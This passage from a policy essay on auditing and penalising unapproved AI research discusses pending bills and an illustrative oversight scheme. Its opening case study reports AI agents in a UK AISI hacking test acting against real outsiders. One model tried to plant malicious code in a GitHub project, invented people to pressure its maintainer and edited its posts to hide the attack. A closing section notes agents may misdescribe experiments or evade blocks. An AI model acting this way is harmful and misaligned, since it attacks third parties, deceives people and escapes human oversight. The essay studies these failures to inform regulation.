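The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026 it gave several models a hacking exercise on a simulated computer network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 attempts at the exercise. In ten of them, AI agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

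In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Unlike in the other cases, nobody planned an experiment on outsiders. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and as a trusted tester it could switch off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI describes the agents' actions, not the test, as "unsanctioned". No published account identifies an approval that AISI needed and lacked. The case most resembles an approved project whose AI agents exceed its scope on their own.

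AISI's security team discovered the problem on 28 July, when it noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour. But the agents had been acting against outsiders since 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the exercise in real time. The maintainer had resisted the code without knowing that a government test had produced it.

AISI published its report on 4 August, only a week after the discovery. Before that, it told GitHub what had happened, helped remove what the agents had left there and worked with the site to notify the users the agents had contacted. The Zurich team sent no such message to the Reddit users, who had to learn about the experiment from the moderators.

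### Who was responsible for the agents

An overseer can't usefully fine an AI model, so responsibility has to fall on the people who built it or ran it. In August, AISI accepted much of the blame. It had left internet access open as models became more capable, and it had not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise seem to the agent impossible to solve without going beyond it. Anthropic's first statement likewise focused on testing. The company told Axios that the incident showed the need for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

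On 23 October both organisations published further analyses, which put more of the responsibility on the model. AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm however a model behaves, but that the model's failure to respect limits also contributed. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often went ahead with the attack in replays of the test, even where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

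Anthropic also reran the incident from a point shortly before the attack. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 attacked in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The other models faced similar conditions and mostly did not attack, which is good evidence that AISI's mistakes were not the whole explanation. In its defence, Anthropic said its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, and AISI had run the model without its usual safeguards. But the company accepted that the failures pointed to wider problems with how the model behaved in evaluations.

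No public body appears to have penalised either organisation. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service, but AISI describes no response from GitHub beyond cooperating in the cleanup. The Record reported that this and similar incidents had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. Criminal law is hard to apply because hacking offences generally require a person who meant to do it. AISI is also part of a government department, and no outside regulator of AI testing existed to investigate it.

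The main consequences were therefore voluntary changes by the two organisations. AISI promised tighter control over internet access, live monitoring, checks that each exercise has a permitted solution, and a search of past tests for similar behaviour. Anthropic set requirements that outside testers must meet before running its unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. It announced its wider security changes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

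### An outside check on the investigators

AISI said in August that it also intended to have METR, the independent evaluator, review the incident, but the two were still settling the scope. Anthropic had separately hired METR to investigate four other incidents, in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests run by a different partner. Anthropic gave METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and let its employees share confidential information. The agreement initially ran for eight weeks and could be extended.

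Those four incidents are a useful test of whether companies can investigate themselves. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and reported three incidents on 30 July. It found the fourth, which dated from January, only in August, because it was gathering records for an outside investigation by METR that had not yet produced any findings. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no others as serious.

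Anthropic also changed its account of what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models believed they were attacking a simulation. Within months it publicly corrected this more flattering account, concluding that the models had ignored considerable evidence that their targets were real and acknowledging that it had relied too heavily on the models' own explanations. Overseers should probably treat any organisation's early report as provisional, even when the organisation is trying to be open.

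### Who acted first

In these cases, outsiders often objected before any official body acted, and private organisations imposed most of the penalties.

| Case | Who objected or intervened first | First penalty or remedy | Penalty from a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Academics and journalists | Expression of concern, about a month after publication | None known |
| Minnesota | Readers of the paper's summary | Ban by Linux developers, eight months after the patches | None known |
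| Zurich | The forum's moderators | University's warning to the principal investigator | None known |
| AISI | The project's maintainer | AISI stopped the test within an hour of the alert | None known |

Private sanctions followed some of these studies, but no regulator is known to have penalised anyone. Regulators may not have had time to act on the Zurich and AISI studies, but that hardly explains the lack of penalties for Facebook or Minnesota. A more likely reason is that regulators lacked a clear rule to enforce. Facebook had no duty to seek approval, Minnesota's board decided that its rules did not apply, and the Zurich committee could only advise.

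The Zurich case partly contradicts the pattern. The university, a public institution, warned the principal investigator before Reddit announced any legal demands. It acted as an employer might, without waiting for a court or regulator. AISI is a clearer exception because it is an official body that discovered the agents' behaviour, stopped it and told the public. Public organisations can act quickly when they employ the researchers or run the tests, because they control the work directly, whereas a data protection commissioner must first decide whom she is investigating.

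Private organisations were sometimes slow too. The Linux developers could have banned the university in November 2020, when Lu publicised the study, but did so five months later over a different set of patches. Once they decided to act, they could impose the ban quickly because they didn't need to hold a hearing or meet a standard of proof. But the ban covered everyone at the university, including programmers who had never heard of Lu's experiment. Those programmers could only ask the developers to reconsider, whereas a regulator that penalised hundreds of people on a suspicion would face an appeal.

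Private penalties also depend on who has power over the researchers. Reddit could threaten the Zurich researchers because they had used its site without permission, but its bans had little practical effect because the team had already finished collecting its data. In 2012 Facebook experimented on its own platform, so the journal was the only private body with any power over the study.

These four cases can't show how often AI studies break or bypass approval rules, or what usually follows. They are famous partly because outsiders objected publicly, so a list of famous cases will exaggerate how often outsiders act first. It will also undercount action by regulators, because regulators such as OHRP settle some problems without publicity.

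These cases also all became public because the people responsible disclosed them, which limits what anyone can learn from them. Facebook and the Minnesota researchers published their work, the Zurich team told the moderators, and AISI reported its own incident. A company that runs a similar experiment and keeps quiet may face no complaint, and if penalties fall mainly on those who disclose, other companies have a reason to keep quiet too.

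## How audits and penalties could be designed for AI research

Regulators had no clear rule to enforce after the Facebook, Minnesota and Zurich experiments. Since 2024, American legislators and campaigners have drafted several bills that would give regulators clearer powers over AI, with penalties ranging from $10,000 a day to 20 years in prison. None has become law. Most of the bills would penalise a company for withholding information or releasing a model, but few would do so for starting an experiment without permission.

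### Permits and daily fines

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, proposed a permit system for advanced AI in April 2024. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) also included monitoring of computing hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. The draft sorted AI systems into tiers of concern and would have required permits only for developers of the more worrying systems. It had no sponsor in Congress when it was released, according to a news report quoted in *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong. A year later, the Center published a new version that emphasised testing.

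In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would also require testing rather than permits. It would cover anyone who trains, or takes steps to start training, an AI system using more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would owe at least $1 million a day. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

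A developer would not have to pass the tests, however. It could receive a report describing serious dangers and release the system anyway. It also wouldn't need permission to train or experiment on the system.

Unusually, the fine has a minimum but no maximum. Suppose a developer would gain $50 million by releasing a model five months early without joining the programme. At the minimum of $1 million a day, 150 days would cost it $150 million, so the fine should deter the developer if it thinks it has at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would deter it much less. But the minimum would also apply to minor breaches, so a developer that handed over one document a week late would owe at least $7 million, and the bill sets out no procedure for appealing. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action since the Senate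 referred it to a committee on the day it was introduced.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have tied fines to the size of the project. A penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024). A developer that spent $100 million on computing would have risked a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation. This approach spares small projects large fines, but fines would also shrink as better algorithms let developers train equally dangerous models for less.

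### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a more detailed bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), on 23 July 2026. It had five original co-sponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill also covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its duties increase with the size of the company. A "large" developer has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and earned more than $50 million. A "very large" one has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion.

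The bill would require large developers to register with the Commerce Department before developing or operating a frontier model. They would register their company, owners and contacts, but not their projects, and the bill gives the department no power to refuse them. They would also have to follow a published safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year, much as Illinois will require.

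Very large developers would need a second kind of outsider, a licensed "independent verification organization", to judge whether their safety measures were good enough. This would fix a weakness of the Illinois law, which lets each company write much of the standard that its auditor applies. The verifier would have to examine risks from models used only inside the company. It would report at least every six months, and the government would receive each report when the company did, so managers could not ask for changes first.

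| Breach under the FRONTIER Act | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Large developer operates without registering | $10,000 a day |
| Developer breaks its duties on frameworks, audits, reports or verification | $1 million per violation per day |
| Anyone bound by an emergency order breaks it | $10 million per violation per day |
| Anyone wilfully breaks an emergency order | 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine |

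The penalty for not registering comes to $3.65 million a year, about 1% of what the smallest company covered would typically spend on AI. The $1 million penalty might also apply to failure to register, because both provisions are in the same section of the bill, but Congress should state this clearly.

The emergency orders are the part most relevant to unapproved research. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a company's development, internal use or release of a model if the activity presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". He could begin with a provisional order, normally after warning the company and giving it a chance to fix the problem. The company would have ten days to request a hearing, and he would have to rule on the request within 30 days. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and he could renew it if he made new findings.

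An overseer could therefore halt a dangerous experiment before anyone was hurt, but only once a catastrophe was close. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and welcomed the bill, wants the government to be able to push companies to fix weaknesses earlier. Under the bill's current text, a company must describe how it will respond to its verifier's recommendations. Later regulations would determine when it must carry them out.

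The bill also handles computing thresholds badly. Officials could raise the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only Congress could lower it. Some leading models already fall below it because they are trained efficiently, so the law might miss more of them each year. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own rules on audits and incident reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic co-sponsor, said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

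In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November. Democrats take over the committee in January 2027 (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Bills not passed by the end of the congressional term on 3 January lapse, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce theirs. Trahan belongs to the incoming majority, so the bill may have a better chance than most.

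### Bans on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much harsher law in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before releasing advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

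These penalties depend on an unsettled definition of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, includes systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which some models already on sale arguably do. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes a stricter definition, under which a system must exceed human performance across most domains. A researcher who risks 20 years in prison needs to know which definition applies before starting work.

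Dissolution might also discourage honesty. A company that discovered one of its models had crossed the line by accident would have a strong reason to hide it, since the summary offers no milder penalty for companies that come forward. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. President Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence and not "rein it in". Sanders had earlier drafted the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would slow safe projects as well as dangerous ones by stopping the construction of new data centres until Congress passed AI safety laws.

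The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that warns superintelligence could cause human extinction, went further in November 2025 by drafting a treaty. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the American bills' threshold, and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 processors in a monitored facility.

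The treaty would also ban some research, such as work on more efficient training methods. The ban follows from the computing limit, because a better algorithm lets a developer build a more capable model without exceeding the limit. But it would be far harder to enforce than a limit on chips. A mathematician can improve an algorithm with a whiteboard and a laptop, and inspectors might learn of it only from a colleague. Governments would also have to punish people for ideas that had not yet harmed anyone.

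If a country defied MIRI's proposed treaty, members could begin with economic sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its AI facilities. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and no government appears to have adopted it.

### Funders, conferences and suppliers of computing power

Private organisations could impose some penalties without waiting for a legislature. *Ethics and society review* (2021), by Michael Bernstein and colleagues, describes a Stanford University programme that withheld certain AI grants until researchers had discussed their project's risks to society with a panel. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers surveyed, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These self-reports don't show that the projects became safer,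 but they suggest that academics will tolerate review of harms to society, which ordinary ethics committees don't consider.

AI conferences could refuse papers on certain experiments unless the authors had registered them in advance. Medical journals did this for clinical trials in 2005. Between May and October of that year, the number of trials on the main American register rose from 13,153 to 22,714, as Deborah Zarin and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine. The threat of rejection worked quickly because medical researchers needed to publish in those journals. It would probably work on academic AI researchers too, but not on a company that publishes nothing.

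Suppliers of computing power could help enforce rules on AI research, even against companies that publish nothing. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim and colleagues, proposed that these suppliers keep records, verify what large customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill, would have created a federal office to oversee advanced models, chips and cloud computing, but it lapsed when that Congress ended weeks later. Cutting off a customer's computing power stops a large experiment at once. However, the biggest AI companies own data centres or have close ties to the firms that do, and a supplier will hesitate to cut off its best customer. Suppliers also can't easily tell a forbidden experiment from a permitted one when both use the same chips.

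### An illustrative scheme

None of these proposals would give an overseer everything it needs to deal with unapproved AI research. The table uses a hypothetical scheme to show how the parts could fit together. No government or organisation has proposed this scheme, and its numbers are assumptions.

| Choice | Rule in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Which research needs approval | Experiments on a short public list, whoever pays for them |
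| Who attests | The project leader and a senior manager, before work starts |
| How projects are registered | Each approved project gets a number, and suppliers must see it before running a large listed experiment |
| Who audits | Licensed auditors, assigned by the regulator and paid from a fee on all large developers |
| Who can order work to stop | The institution at any time; the regulator for 14 days; a tribunal for longer |
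| How penalties rise | Correction, a pause, a fine larger than the gain, then a ban on the people responsible |
| Who hears appeals | The same independent tribunal, within 14 days |

Researchers would need approval for the four kinds of work on the list. The first is increasing a model's ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, or removing its safeguards against doing so. The second is letting a model that is skilled at hacking reach systems outside the laboratory. The third is letting AI agents train a more capable successor without a person approving each major step. The fourth is secretly testing a model's influence on people.

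A list like this is narrower than China's requirement to review work that may pose ethical risks, and easier for researchers to apply. It also avoids a problem with computing thresholds, which can exclude small experiments that are dangerous and include large ones that are harmless. But someone will eventually invent a dangerous experiment that isn't on the list, so the regulator would need the power to add entries quickly. It should not punish work that began before the relevant entry was added.

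Requiring a manager's signature makes it harder for a company to blame a junior engineer. Managers would also sign statements that projects close to the list fall outside it, so that auditors could check some of those statements. Having the regulator assign auditors removes the main conflict of interest in the Illinois law.

The FRONTIER Act is a poor model for appeals. If a company challenged a provisional order from the Secretary of Commerce, the Secretary or a hearing officer he chose would hear the challenge. The bill puts the burden of proof on the Secretary and lets the company see the information he relied on. An independent tribunal could keep both protections without having an official review his own decision.

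### The scheme in three cases

Suppose a professor and a doctoral student use an AI model to argue with 300 members of an online forum, without telling them. They skip review because they believe that research on public posts is exempt. A conference asks for the project's review approval number, finds that there isn't one and tells the university.

The university stops the study that day and preserves the data. Emails show that the pair had discussed the rules but misunderstood them, so the regulator treats the case as an honest mistake. The researchers must tell all 300 people and may keep only the data of those who agree. If 120 agree, the researchers lose 60% of their data, and the remaining sample may be too biased to publish. An outside reviewer also checks their next three projects. Other research at the university continues. If the emails had shown that the professor knew the rule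 and told the student to keep quiet, the professor could be barred from leading listed experiments for two years, while the student might receive only a warning.

In the second case, a company registers an experiment to find out how much its new model could help someone make a toxin. The team starts 30 days before receiving approval. A manager notices, halts the work and reports it to the regulator within three days.

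Suppose a month's lead over competitors is worth $10 million to a company. If the company reports itself, the regulator pauses the project for 30 days, which takes away that lead, but waives a further fine of $30 million. A company that kept quiet would lose the full $40 million if caught. Confessing is cheaper if the company thinks its chance of getting caught is above 25%. If the chance were only 5%, the total penalty would have to exceed $200 million for confessing to be cheaper.

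If companies get a discount on fines for reporting their own violations, the regulator should still check those reports. An auditor would compare each report with the company's computing records, and the company would lose its discount if, for example, it admitted one early experiment but had run four. The findings themselves would go to the people who need them to make the model safer. The FRONTIER Act contains no discount for self-reporting, but most of its fines have only a maximum, so a court could take a company's report into account.

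In the third and hardest case, an anonymous developer abroad takes a freely available model, removes its safeguards against helping with biological weapons, and posts the new weights online. A thousand people download them before anyone notices.

The regulator can ask websites to remove the files and cloud companies to refuse to run them. Cloud companies can recognise an exact copy automatically, but a user can change a few numbers in the file so that it no longer matches. Removing every public copy would still leave a thousand private ones. An order under the FRONTIER Act would work no better, because it takes effect only when officials serve it on the developer, and they don't know who the developer is. The Act's rule on derived models extends an order to later models trained on a banned model's outputs, but it would also help only against someone officials could find.

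If the developer rented computers, payment records might eventually reveal a name, and the developer's own government might prosecute. Until then, the regulator's best course is to limit the damage. It could test what the model can do, then warn companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully. Punishment adds little here, and a better scheme would have tried to stop the original company from releasing weights that were so easy to misuse.

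### Objections about definitions, secrets and flight

AI research is hard to separate from development, since a team may train a model to study deception and then use the same model in a product. This is a serious problem for the EU's AI Act, which exempts work done before a product goes on the market. It matters much less for a scheme that lists dangerous activities, because removing a model's safeguards carries the same risk whether the team calls it research or development. Some cases would still be borderline, so researchers would need a quick way to ask whether the list covered their project.

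Inspectors could also leak secrets. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would increase this risk by letting one department collect the weights of the most powerful American models, which foreign spies would want to steal. The FRONTIER Act is more careful and would let a company make its yearly auditors work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents. Such limits can hide a breach, so the bill would require verifiers, though not the yearly auditors, to describe in their reports any material limits on what they could see. Auditors looking for unapproved experiments mostly need logs and approval records, and would seldom need access to a model's weights.

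Strict rules might drive work abroad. Small experiments could move easily, since a researcher needs only a laptop. Large training runs are harder to move because they depend on data centres, electricity and scarce chips. Many companies also want to keep selling to American or European customers, and a country could apply its rules to anyone who sells there. The objection is therefore weaker for the biggest developers, but it still stands for the anonymous developer in the third case. Only an agreement between governments would answer it there, and the MIRI treaty shows how intrusive that agreement might have to be.

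### Could a government misuse these powers?

A government that can halt research can also use that power against a company that criticises it or competes with a favoured firm. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 makes this a practical concern, whatever the department's reasons were.

The best reply is that a government without a proper procedure will use whatever powers it has. The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to explain a final order in writing, publish it with any necessary redactions, and send it to Congress within three days. A company could then challenge it in court.

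These protections have gaps. Until the Secretary issued a final order, courts could review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. If a month's lead is worth $10 million, a baseless 45-day order would cost a company $15 million before a judge could consider any other objection. The illustrative scheme limits the first order to 14 days to reduce this harm. But no procedure can fully protect companies from a government determined to abuse its power. Officials could, for example, give a different reason for an action, such as trade policy, and avoid the procedure altogether.

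### Objections about speed and staff

Safety researchers would bear much of the burden because they deliberately remove safeguards, provoke deception and test whether models can help with weapons. Their work would fall on the list more often than that of most product teams. A 30-day review of a two-day test could make urgent safety work nearly impossible.

Exempting all safety research would be a mistake, because the UK AI Security Institute was testing for dangerous abilities when its agents attacked a real software project. A regulator could approve a whole category of a laboratory's tests for a year if the laboratory kept them isolated from the internet and allowed surprise checks. Researchers would then wait for approval once a year rather than before every test. The FRONTIER Act makes a related allowance by repeating California's exception to reporting requirements for deception in tests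 designed to provoke it.

Agencies may not have the staff to run these audits and penalties. OHRP is already badly short of people, and AI companies pay specialists far more than a government can. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would do most of the technical work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough of them. But the duty to hire a verifier starts a year after the government first licenses one with spare capacity, so it would never begin if no qualified organisation applied. Verifiers would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes, so the government would have to keep them careful by threatening to revoke their licences, and it would need staff who know enough to follow through. A small staff could at least manage the oversight of a short list of dangerous experiments.

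AI agents pose a newer difficulty because they can start experiments faster than a committee can read about them. Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 experiments overnight and 1% of them are on the list of those that need review. If each review takes half an hour, reviewers will have 50 hours of work the next morning, all on experiments that have already been run.

The committee could approve limits instead of individual experiments. For example, it might let the agents test any training method on models below a certain level of ability, with no internet access and a fixed computing budget. Software outside the agents' control would block anything beyond those limits until a person approved it, and the manager who signed the attestation would be responsible for making sure the block worked. In the illustration, the agents would have to wait for a person's approval before starting those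 100 experiments.

An agent might still describe a forbidden experiment as a permitted one, or find a way around the block. The controls should restrict what agents can do, such as which networks and datasets they can reach, rather than rely on what they report. This would slow some research down. But a company that can't build such limits can't know whether its agents are staying within their approval, so a regulator would have good reason to refuse it permission to run them unattended.
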